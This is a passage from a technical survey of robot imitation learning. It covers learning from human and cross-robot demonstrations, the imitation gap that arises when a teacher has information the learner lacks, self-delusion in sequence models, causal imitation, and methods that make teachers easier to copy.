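where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\beta_k$ sets the amount. The network learns to reverse these steps. A little noise hides details such as the exact angle of the wrist. With more noise, only the rough course of the movement remains, and a side grasp looks much like a grasp from above.

X-Diffusion uses this in three stages:

1. Train a classifier on noisy human and robot movements to estimate the probability that a movement came from the robot.
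2. For each human movement, find the first noise step $k^*$ at which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5.
3. Train the policy on robot movements at all noise levels, but on each human movement only from step $k^*$ upwards.

Human demonstrations therefore help the robot learn the rough course of a movement. It learns the fine details from robot demonstrations and from human demonstrations that the classifier cannot distinguish from robot ones.

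Pace and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones for each. Its average success rate was 16% higher than those of earlier methods. They also trained a policy on only the human demonstrations that the robot had replayed successfully. That policy did better than one trained on all of them without selection, but X-Diffusion did better still on every task. Each task had only ten trials, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain, but the overall pattern suggests that even infeasible demonstrations contain useful information.

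X-Diffusion's gain was larger for hanging up a mug, where it used much of the human data, than for standing a bottle upright, where it used less. The classifier measures how closely a human movement resembles the robot's, which is only a rough guide to whether the robot could perform it. With five robot demonstrations per task, a human movement may look unlike the robot's only because none of them happened to include it. X-Diffusion would then discard useful detail.

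### Training on many robots

Another approach is to train one policy on so many robot bodies that it learns what they have in common. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They trained policies on data from nine robot arms. They put the commands in a common format but did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same command could produce different movements on different robots.

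RT-1-X, a small network with 35 million parameters, was trained on pooled data from different robots. On five robots with little data of their own, its average success rate was 50% higher than that of the original methods. On a robot with plenty of data, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 92% for the same network trained on that robot's data alone. RT-2-X, a much larger network also trained on pooled data, reached 91%. So pooling data from different robots can hurt a model that is too small to absorb it.

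RT-2-X also learned skills from other robots' data. On tasks that appeared in another robot's data but not in the test robot's, it succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model trained without the pooled data. Removing the dataset that contained those skills reduced success to 42.8%. However, these robots were all arms, and O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots with very different sensors or ways of moving.

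### Adding human video

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as one more kind of robot. They worked at the robotics company Physical Intelligence with its model π0.5, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model had already trained on many robots, homes and tasks. They then trained it further on equal parts robot data and human video, with three hours of video for each of three tasks and five hours for egg sorting. Each test involved something that only the human videos showed:

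| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data alone | With human video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filling a spice rack | New kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | New bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the others give the share of objects or eggs placed correctly.

The gains depended on how broad the earlier robot training was. Human video did not help when the model had trained on none or a quarter of the available combinations of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, it did not help even when the model had trained on half of the combinations, and it may have made performance worse. The benefit appeared with broader training and grew when the training also included data from other kinds of robot.

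Kareer and colleagues also plotted the model's internal features for human and robot images. The two sets of features were separate without robot pretraining and overlapped more as the pretraining became more diverse. This fits their explanation that diverse pretraining leads the model to represent people and robots similarly, but it does not prove that the overlap caused the gains. The more diverse training sets may also have been larger.

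Human video worked nearly as well as data from the target robot on the egg and dresser tasks, but on the table-clearing task it led to a score of 25%, compared with 65% for the target robot's data. Data from a different robot arm also scored lower than the target robot's data on that task.

**Finger movements.** In those experiments, the model learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human video can teach finger movements too. The NVIDIA-led team first trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, with the hand movements mapped onto a robot hand with 22 joints. They then trained it on a much smaller set of matched recordings, about 50 hours from people and 4 hours from the robot, and finally on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, such as sorting cards, using tongs and transferring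 liquid with a syringe.

The full procedure improved the average success rate by 54% over a model without pretraining. To isolate the effect of the video, Zheng and colleagues left out the matched recordings and varied only the amount of human data. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The error in predicting human hand movements fell along the curve

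$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D,$$

where $D$ is the amount of video. The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the formula only makes sense in thousands of hours, since the error would otherwise be negative above about 3,000 hours. On that reading, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002.

When Zheng and colleagues pretrained on wrist movements alone, without finger movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. The matched recordings helped most when robot data were scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the full model scored 88% at folding a shirt. With the same amount of data per bottle, it scored 55% at unscrewing bottles. Models trained without the large video set failed, as did models trained without the matched recordings.

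*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) provides further evidence that more human video helps. Success on four real tasks rose with every increase in video, from 0 to 7,831 hours, while the robot data and the number of training steps stayed fixed.

Small amounts of human video can also be useful. *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a robot system that costs under $300 and a model that NVIDIA had already trained. For each of four tasks, it combined 100 human demonstrations with 20 robot demonstrations. Recording took 8 to 15 minutes per task for the human demonstrations and 10 to 40 minutes for the robot ones. The average score was 0.51 after training on robot data alone, 0.75 after training on human data and then robot data, and 0.88 after training on both mixed together. Spending the extra minutes on more robot demonstrations instead might also have produced part of this gain, since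 going from 10 to 20 of them had already raised the score from 0.26 to 0.51.

### How much the body still matters

Diverse training seems to reduce the effect of body differences, especially for recognising a scene, choosing an object and knowing where it goes. Zheng and colleagues' results extend this to finger movements, but their robot's hand was built much like a human one. They also tested a robot with a shorter arm and a three-fingered hand. Pretraining on human data raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, though its training also included some of the robot's own data.

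The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes it as an open question how much of the gain depends on the human-like hand and whether the method works equally well for very different hands. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Kareer and colleagues report testing whether removing infeasible demonstrations improves their results, so it is unclear whether feasibility scoring still helps at this scale.

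## Copying someone who has information the learner lacks

A learner with the same body as the demonstrator can still fail if the demonstrator knew something the learner cannot observe. Developers often create this situation on purpose. They write a teacher that reads every object's position from a simulator, which makes it easy to build and effective, and then train a learner that sees only through cameras to copy it. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's the imitation gap, and work out what the learner's best copy looks like.

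### The best copy is an average

Let $s$ be the full situation, including everything that has happened so far, and let $f(s)$ be the part of it that the learner observes. The learner has to act the same way in any two situations that look the same to it. Suppose that training minimises the behaviour-cloning loss over situations $S$ that occur with frequencies $\mu$, and that the learner's network can express any policy that depends only on its observations. If $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy, the learner's best copy after observing $o$ is

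$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\pi_T(a \mid S)\,\big|\, f(S) = o\big].$$

When the learner cannot tell several situations apart, it takes each action with the teacher's average probability across them, weighted by how often each situation occurs in training.

To prove this, we group together training situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Within each group, the learner must use the same action probabilities $q(a)$, so its average loss there is $-\sum_a \bar p(a)\log q(a)$, where $\bar p(a)$ is the teacher's average probability of action $a$ in that group. By Gibbs' inequality, this loss is smallest when $q$ equals $\bar p$.

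One example is the robot that copies a person walking around an obstacle its sensors cannot detect. If the obstacle is there in 30% of the recordings, $\bar p$ is 0.3 for the detour and 0.7 for the straight path. The robot will make the detour 30% of the time, whether or not the obstacle is there, so when it is there, the robot will walk into it 70% of the time. Always making the detour would be safe but would raise the loss.

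Training on squared distance can be even worse, because the best prediction is then the average command. If the demonstrator swerves left for some hidden obstacles and equally far right for others, the robot learns to go straight ahead.

The result assumes a network that can express any suitable policy and training that finds the best one, so neither a larger network nor more recordings will remove the gap. *RAIL* (2026) states that there is no gap if the teacher's extra information makes no difference to its action once the learner's observation is known. For example, a teacher that also knows the colour of the obstacle is no harder to copy if it never uses the colour.

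### Four doors, three of them unlocked

Weihs and colleagues illustrate how bad the average can be with a game they call poisoned doors. The player faces four doors and may open one. Door 1 has a combination lock, and opening it earns 1 point. The code is the same in every game, and a wrong code earns nothing. Doors 2, 3 and 4 are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random for each game, earns 2 points, and the player loses 2 points for opening either of the other two.

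The teacher knows where the 2 points are and always opens that door. To the learner, all games look the same at the start, so its best copy opens doors 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. It earns, on average,

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2) = -\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A player without the teacher's information does best by entering the code and collecting 1 point every time. The learner cannot pick this up by copying the teacher, which never enters the code because its own best policy, given what it knows, always earns 2 points. DAgger does not help either, since a teacher asked for advice would still name the door with the 2 points.

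The code in their experiment had ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, giving 59,049 possibilities. Pure imitation scored −0.59, which may be slightly above −0.67 because it is the expected best result from ten random training settings. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error on rewards, scored 0, presumably because it learned to avoid the unlocked doors but never found the code. Standard ways of combining the two scored −0.17, while the researchers' own combination, ADVISOR, scored 1.

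### The missing behaviour is often exploration

In the doors game, the learner has no way to find out what the teacher knows. In other tasks it often could, but a teacher that already has the information never demonstrates how to look for it.

Weihs and colleagues show this with a corridor of squares numbered from $-N$ to $N$. The player starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight to it. The learner sees only $i$ squares in each direction, though it remembers where it has been. It should pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn around if the goal isn't there.

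Imitation instead teaches the learner to wander. Until the learner has seen an end of the corridor, the teacher's advice is "left" in half of the situations that look the same to the learner and "right" in the other half. The best imitator therefore chooses left or right at random, with equal probability, at each step until it happens to see an end, and then heads for the goal.

The number of extra steps caused by copying grows quickly with the length of the corridor. The sensible policy walks in one direction and sees an end after $N-i$ steps, whereas the copy walks randomly and needs $(N-i)^2$ steps on average. After that, both need another $N$ steps on average. With $i=1$, the sensible policy takes 7 steps and the copy takes 13 when $N=4$, compared with 199 and 9,901 when $N=100$.

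In a two-dimensional version, the researchers varied how far the teacher and the learner could each see, and trained 25 policies for each combination. Learners performed almost as well as possible when the teacher had planned with the same view as theirs. Giving the teacher even a slightly wider view made the learners much slower, although the largest differences did not always produce the worst learners.

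In another of their tests, the demonstrations lack only one action that the learner needs. The learner has to cross a grid of lava streams, where one wrong step ends the attempt. With the lights on, imitation scored 0.88 out of 1. In a dark version, the learner sees nothing until it uses a switch to turn on the lights, which then stay on. The teacher finds its way with a map and never uses the switch. Imitation scored 0 in the dark version, even though the grid was smaller than in the lit one.

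### A learner that takes its own guess as evidence

The coin-tossing copy in the corridor comes from training on situations that cover every possible path equally. Recordings of the teacher would cover only the paths it takes, and in those a first step to the right always means the goal is on the right. A learner that remembers its own moves would therefore choose its first step at random and then keep going in that direction with complete confidence. Half the time it would reach an end with no goal, a situation no recording contains.

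*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this failure in sequence models, which predict each action from everything that came before it, including their own earlier actions. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. The demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model trains on recordings that show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not how the demonstrator knew.

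As a predictor of the demonstrator, the model works perfectly. Before the choice, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If it sees the demonstrator reach for box 1, it can conclude that the prize is there:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opens 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

If the model now picks a box at random and gets box 1, that choice becomes part of the sequence from which it makes its next prediction. By the same calculation, it then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, as it would have after picking box 2.

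The calculation is wrong because the model's choice, unlike the demonstrator's, had nothing to do with where the prize was. In the theory of causality, setting a variable from outside is an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$. An intervention reveals nothing about the causes that would normally have determined the variable, so the correct answer is

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{opens 1})) = P(\text{prize in 1}) = \tfrac12.$$

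Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. It does no harm in the two-box example, because the model has already made its only choice, but it does harm when the model has more decisions to make.

**Five slot machines.** Their next example has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a learner tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the demonstrator's, the probability that machine 3 is the best is

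$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac13.$$

The probability was 1/5 before the pull, so the learner has become more confident in the machine after losing. If the learner treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out and the probability falls to 0.25/3.25, or about 8%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the learner treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

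Engineers had seen this behavior before they had this explanation for it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls it latching and lists earlier driving projects in which the learner kept repeating its last steering, braking or acceleration command. Language models can do something similar. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses the author of a research paper and then treats that guess as fact in the rest of its answer.

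Ortega and colleagues propose avoiding the delusion by letting the learner act during training. At each step, the demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what it would have done, and the learner trains to predict that. Because the history pairs the learner's own actions with the demonstrator's advice, training teaches the learner that its past choices are not evidence about the hidden fact.

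The procedure is much like DAgger but serves a different purpose. DAgger deals with unfamiliar situations, and it matters less if the learner can predict the demonstrator exactly. This procedure addresses self-delusion, which persists no matter how good the model is or how many recordings it has.

Recordings alone are not enough for this training. As soon as the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't work, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what was hidden.

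Douglas and colleagues prove that the delusion can be removed without the demonstrator, by repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results. This works because the new data contain cases where the guess was wrong. It requires an environment in which the model can act and the results can be recorded.

### When a copy can match the demonstrator

Some missing information cannot be recovered. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a learner that studies drivers from drone footage. The drone records the speed and position of each car, but drivers also watch the brake lights of the car in front, which are invisible from above. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the drivers always earn the full reward of 1. A learner that exactly matches the frequencies of their actions earns 0.5, because it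 brakes at the wrong moments.

They then give a test for whether imitation is possible, based on a diagram of what causes what. The first step is to remove the arrows that run from the action to its effects. If the action is then independent of the outcome, given some set of variables the learner can see, the learner can match the demonstrator's performance by predicting the action from those variables. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee a match in every world that fits the diagram. The brake-light example fails the test because the lights affect both the driver's action and whether that action is safe. If they affected only the action, the learner could safely ignore them.

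The test also shows that using more observations can make imitation worse. In a second driving example, the learner can see a car on the left, whose driver reacts to the same brake lights but also to the weather. If the learner uses the left-hand car as a clue to the brake lights, its actions depend on the weather in a way the demonstrator's did not, and the weather also affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's reward distributions. It was 0.29 when the learner used both cars and 0.002 when it used only the car in front.

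The impossibility result relies on the diagram alone, and the recorded frequencies sometimes make imitation possible anyway. In one of the paper's examples that fails the test, a learner that always takes the same action still matches the demonstrator's average reward of 0.82.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to several decisions in a row. In one example, a car without microphones copies a driver who reacts to car horns. If the car's cameras cover its back and sides, it can work out from the traffic when a horn would sound, and can match the driver. Without side cameras, it scores 0.5 instead of 1. An early mistake can also be harmless if a later action makes the earlier one irrelevant to the outcome.

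In the brake-light example, the hidden information affects a single decision and leaves no trace that the learner could use. Many hidden facts last longer, and the learner may be able to discover them. For example, a robot can find out how heavy a box is by lifting it. For cases where the learner's history eventually contains everything the demonstrator knew, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves the same limit on the learner's shortfall as when the demonstrator has no extra information.

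Swamy and colleagues study tasks in which a hidden context, such as the best slot machine, stays the same throughout an attempt. They show that the learner can eventually do as well as the demonstrator if three conditions hold:

- The observations reveal enough about the context over time.
- Early mistakes can be put right later.
- The learner uses its history and trains on-policy, meaning on its own attempts.

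Let $J(\pi_E)$ and $J(\pi)$ be the total rewards of the demonstrator and the learner over $T$ steps. For DAgger and similar methods, Swamy and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)}{T} \le \varepsilon H,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the learner's long-run error in matching the demonstrator in the situations it gets into itself, and $H$ limits how much a single mistake can cost a demonstrator who then takes over. If $\varepsilon$ falls to zero as the context becomes clear, the average shortfall does too. The equivalent limit for behaviour cloning adds up the errors from the whole attempt, including the early ones that the learner could not avoid. For some tasks, they prove, cloning really does perform that badly.

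They tested this on the slot machines with 2,000 pulls per attempt. The on-policy learner matched the demonstrator at every setting where the feedback carried any information. Behaviour cloning did so only at some settings, and a small change in the feedback's noise could make it succeed or fail. When it failed, it kept pulling its first machine and was right one time in five, no better than chance. Cloning worked at more settings when the demonstrator made more mistakes, probably because the recordings then looked more like the learner's own attempts.

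The pattern also appeared with a simulated running robot. The demonstrator knew the target speed, while the learner could tell only whether it was currently running too fast or too slow. Seeing a history of the last five steps should therefore have helped the learner, but it made behaviour cloning worse. The history caused no sharp decline with DAgger, which eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with it than without it. Each result comes from only four training runs, but agrees with the theory.

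Poisoned doors doesn't meet these conditions, because opening a door ends the game. The dark lava grid doesn't either, since a wrong step is fatal and nobody demonstrates the switch. The slot machines are a favourable case, because a learner that plays an average of what the demonstrator might do tries several machines, and so explores without having been shown how. Practising on-policy with the demonstrator's advice is not enough when the learner can get the missing information only through an action that the demonstrator would never take.

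### Measuring the gap in driving

A human driver can hear horns, which a self-driving car without a microphone cannot, but the car may have sensors all around that cover the human's blind spots. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then drives in fog. The car should slow down and react to whatever appears, but the recordings show only smooth, fast driving.

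They first isolated the effect in a maze of 13 by 13 squares, where the learner could see the goal only from nearby. A learner that copied a demonstrator that always knew where the goal was fell well short of the best possible result, while one that copied a demonstrator with the same limited view achieved that result.

For driving, they used a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. They trained on 152,808 scenarios of about nine seconds each, tested on 44,097 others, and restricted the learner's perception in several ways. Because nobody knows the best possible policy under each restriction, they compared plain behaviour cloning with cloning plus reinforcement learning that penalised the learner for colliding or leaving the road. Any improvement from the penalties is performance that cloning had missed. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the learner collided or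 left the road.

| What the learner perceives | Off road, cloning | Off road, with penalties | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything recorded | 7.8 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| Own position, with errors of about 3 m | 8.7 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Other vehicles, hidden 70% of the time | 8.0 | 6.9 | 23.0 | 21.7 |
| A circle of 6 m | 5.7 | 4.5 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
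| A circle of 4 m | 7.2 | 4.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| A 120° cone of 4 m | 8.3 | 7.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 |

The penalties made driving safer in almost every setting, but the imitation gap is only one possible reason. They also give the learner information about what to avoid, and they apply in situations that the learner itself gets into, so they would probably help even if it perceived exactly what the human did. If the gap were the main cause, the penalties should help most where perception is most restricted. They did reduce road departures more with the 4 m circle (by 40%) than when the learner perceived everything (14%), but collisions did not follow this pattern. A learner trained by cloning alone also left the road less often with the 6 m circle than with the full view, which the gap does not explain.

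The results for the learner with the cone give more direct support. When trained with penalties, it strayed further from the human's recorded path than it did with plain cloning, but spent less time in collision (3.7% of time steps against 5.7%). So the safer policy for that learner was one the humans had not demonstrated. Grislain and colleagues also noticed that learners trained with penalties braked hard when a road edge or a vehicle came into view, whereas the human drivers had seen it earlier and slowed gently.

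Changing only the demonstrator, as in the maze, gives a clearer measurement. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) did this in *LEAD* with a programmed teacher in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The original teacher knew the exact speed of every vehicle and reacted to pedestrians and cars that the learner's cameras could not see. They limited the teacher to roughly what the learner could sense and made it more cautious where the learner would be unsure. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from each version.

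On routes of about 2 km, the learner's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On routes of about 150 m, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The teacher's score stayed the same, so the learner improved because the teacher had become easier to copy.

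## Changing the teacher so that the learner can copy it

In *LEAD*, the learner drove better once its teacher could no longer see things that the learner's cameras missed. The mildest alternative leaves the teacher unchanged and has the learner copy it only where copying works. Others retrain the teacher or correct particular habits that the learner cannot reproduce.

### Copying only where it works

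ADVISOR, the method with which Weihs and colleagues solved the poisoned doors, combines imitation with reinforcement learning and sets the balance separately for each situation. The learner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(S)\,L_{\text{im}}(S)+(1-w(S))\,L_{\text{RL}}(S)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{im}}$ is the behaviour-cloning loss, $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

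The weight should be high where the learner could reproduce the teacher's action and low where it could not. To estimate this, ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ by imitation alone, using only the learner's observations. The weight is

$$w(s)=e^{-\alpha D(\pi_T(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aux}}(s))},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

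If the teacher always picks one action and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability $q$, the weight is $q^\alpha$. With $\alpha=4$, an action that the auxiliary policy predicts with probability 0.95 gets a weight of 0.81, so the learner mostly imitates. At the poisoned doors, the best prediction gives the teacher's action a probability of only 1/3, so the weight is about 0.01 and the learner relies almost entirely on rewards.

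The dark lava grid shows why both parts are needed. Imitation alone failed there, and reinforcement learning scored 0 even with the lights on. ADVISOR scored 0.80 in the dark. Presumably the learner only had to find the switch by trial and error and could then copy the teacher's route. ADVISOR also worked when the teacher gave random advice near the goal, which no auxiliary policy can predict. It scored 0.94 in that version of the grid, compared with 0.74 for the best ordinary combination of imitation and rewards.

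The gains were smaller in realistic simulated buildings. When the task was to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the task was to find an object of a given type, ADVISOR did slightly worse than reinforcement learning by the end of training (29.9% against 31.6%), but much better after a tenth of the training (22.7% against 11.1%).

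### Exploring without a reward signal

ADVISOR needs a reward signal, which is often missing in tasks that people teach by demonstration. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows et al., 2024) presents a method that works without one. In the paper's main example, there are two doors. Opening the one that hides gold earns 10 points, and opening the one that hides a tiger loses 100. The demonstrator knows which is which and walks straight to the gold. The learner doesn't know, but it can first listen for the tiger, for a penalty of 1 point.

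A learner that copies the demonstrator opens a door at random and earns −45 on average. If listening always reveals the tiger, a learner that listens first earns 9. (Both figures leave out the discount on later rewards.) The demonstrations never include listening, so they contain no information about what it costs. The method therefore takes that information from a prior, a probability distribution that a developer chooses in advance:

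1. Infer the rewards that best explain the demonstrations. The method assumes that a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact $\theta$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a,\theta)/c}$, where $Q$ is the total reward to expect after that action. The smaller the constant $c$, the more reliably the demonstrator picks the best action.
2. Give exploratory actions a reward of $k\,r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and set a prior over $k$.
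3. Find the policy with the highest expected reward, given that the learner will update its beliefs about $\theta$ as it acts.

With $r_{\max}=10$, the true penalty for listening corresponds to $k=-0.1$. As $k$ approaches 1, listening becomes nearly as rewarding as finding the gold, so the learner listens until it is almost certain where the gold is. At $k=1$ it never opens a door. With a low $k$, it listens less and meets the tiger more often. In a larger maze, middle values of $k$ gave about the same return as a hand-written reward function. Without the prior, the learner first chose a door at random.

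The learner explores sensibly only if someone has set a reasonable penalty for exploring. In these experiments, Vuorio and colleagues also gave the method information about which states were safe to explore and the exact rule for updating its beliefs. A fruit-picking robot, another of their examples, would need a source for both.

### Training a teacher to be copied

If the teacher is itself a policy trained in a simulator, developers can change what it learns. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, start from a known limit on how far a learner $\pi$ can fall short of its teacher:

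$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi)\le\frac{2\sqrt2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward at each step, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\varepsilon$ limits the average KL divergence between the two policies in the situations the teacher gets into. Ordinary imitation reduces $\varepsilon$ by adjusting the learner. Messikommer and colleagues adjust the teacher as well, by training it to maximise

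$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)-\lambda\,D(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The second part is the alignment term, weighted by $\lambda$. It acts as a penalty on the reward, so the teacher learns to avoid situations in which the learner would act differently, including ones several steps ahead. Its gradient also updates the teacher's network directly, which moves the teacher's actions closer to the learner's in the situations the teacher still visits.

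Calculating the term exactly would require a camera image for the learner at every step, which is slow to simulate. A third network therefore predicts the learner's action from the teacher's observations. In one task, only 128 of 4,096 parallel simulations had to produce images. Training alternates between improving the teacher and updating the other two networks to account for its changes.

Messikommer and colleagues first tested this on a maze where the teacher could tell safe path squares from lava and the learner could not. An ordinary teacher took the path through the maze, and its learners failed to follow it. The aligned teacher walked around the outside, and its learner reached the goal in every test run.

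They then tested a flying robot that had to avoid pillars and a robot arm that had to open a drawer. The teachers knew where the pillars and the drawer handle were, while the learners had only a camera. The table shows the learners' success rates.

| Training method | Avoiding pillars | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Best other earlier method | 35% | 63% |
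| New method without the alignment term | 38% | 61% |
| New method with the alignment term | 46% | 88% |

For the flying robot, most of the improvement over cloning came without the alignment term, probably because the teacher and learner shared their final layers. The further rise from 38% to 46% with the term is less certain because it rests on three training runs. The change in behaviour is clearer. The angle between the camera and the direction of flight averaged 32° with the term and 63° without it, although no part of the reward specified where to look. In the drawer task, aligned teachers reached for the handle from above or lowered the arm, so that it did not block the camera's view.

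The penalty can make the teacher worse at its task. *RAIL* tests the method on a simulated running robot, with a learner that sees partly masked images. The teacher's return fell from 2,187 to 963, while the learner's rose from −268 with behaviour cloning to 721.

*RAIL*'s own method filters the teacher's input instead. It has one encoder for the teacher's observations and one for the learner's. Training makes the two encoders' features match when the observations come from the same moment and differ otherwise, which favours information present in both observations. The teacher acts only on its encoder's features, and the learner uses the same policy with features from its own encoder. On the running robot, the teacher's return was 2,628 and the learner's was 2,510.

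In another task, the goal was in one of four corners, and only the teacher's observations showed which. A network trained to predict the goal from the teacher's filtered features was right 25.4% of the time, no better than chance, so the teacher had to search the corners. A learner that copied this teacher always found the goal, while one that cloned an ordinary teacher found it 24% of the time. When reinforcement learning was also allowed to adjust the encoders, the hidden information leaked back into the features and the learner's success rate fell to 28%.

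Reinforcement learning on the learner's own observations also solved the corner task every time, so a teacher wasn't really needed there. The teacher was more useful for the running robot, where direct reinforcement learning reached only 1,824.

### Repairing a teacher by studying failures

A teacher can also be a hand-written program, which developers can correct line by line. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took this approach in the MetaFine Open Competition, in which a simulated robot arm performs five precise tasks. The hardest is inserting a letter-shaped peg into a slot with about 4 mm of clearance. The teacher read object positions from the simulator. The learner received only the joint positions, a code for the instruction and an image from a camera on the robot's hand. It had no memory and carried out eight actions between observations.

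The teacher almost always succeeded, but learners trained on its demonstrations often failed. The team calls a teacher imitable if it meets two conditions:

- It takes the same action in any states that the learner cannot tell apart.
- Its margins are wider than the learner's errors, so that its behaviour still works when the learner is slightly off.

The team traced each kind of failure to a condition that was not met and changed the teacher accordingly. One fault was that the teacher paused for up to 25 steps to let the arm settle. A learner without memory has no record of how long it has waited, so it predicted "hold" when the scene was still, which left the scene unchanged and led it to hold again. One network failed in all 240 attempts, typically by gripping the correctly inserted peg until time ran out. The team limited waits to three steps and had the teacher release the peg as soon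 as it was in place.

Another fault appeared when the robot pushed a switch. The teacher always started 4 cm above the contact point, so the learner learned to move down 4 cm rather than to push until it reached the switch. When the learner started 10 mm too high, it stopped about 11 mm short, while the teacher's margin was only 4 mm. The team varied the starting height from 2.5 to 7 cm, so the learner had to judge the distance from the image. Together with shorter waits, this raised success from 439 to 497 of 500 attempts, though the new training set was also twice as large.

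With the letters, the teacher always gripped the peg exactly where it had planned, but the learner was often a few millimetres off and then missed the slot. The team made the teacher sometimes grip off-centre and demonstrate recoveries, and had it take over whenever the learner got into trouble. At first, the teacher rose 2 cm before reaching for the peg in takeovers but went straight down in ordinary demonstrations. This inconsistency led to policy averaging again, this time caused by the teacher, and the learner ended up hovering 1.5 to 2 cm above the peg in 48 of 83 failures.

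The table shows how letter insertion improved with each version.

| Main changes to the demonstrations | Training episodes | Successes in 80 local tests | Official score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,541 | 13 | – |
| Off-centre grips, recoveries and takeovers | 4,067 | 34 | 0.44 |
| Shorter waits and prompt release | 3,818 | 61 | – |
| Takeovers that continue from the current height | 5,358 | 71 | 0.82 |
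| Release only when fully inserted, more takeovers | 9,674 | – | 0.88 |

The rise from 34 to 61 successes is the best evidence that the content of the demonstrations mattered, because the network stayed the same and the number of episodes fell by 6%. It doesn't show which change helped most, since the team made several at once. One fix, opening the gripper gradually, raised local success with the letter "o" from 81% to 92% but didn't improve the official score.

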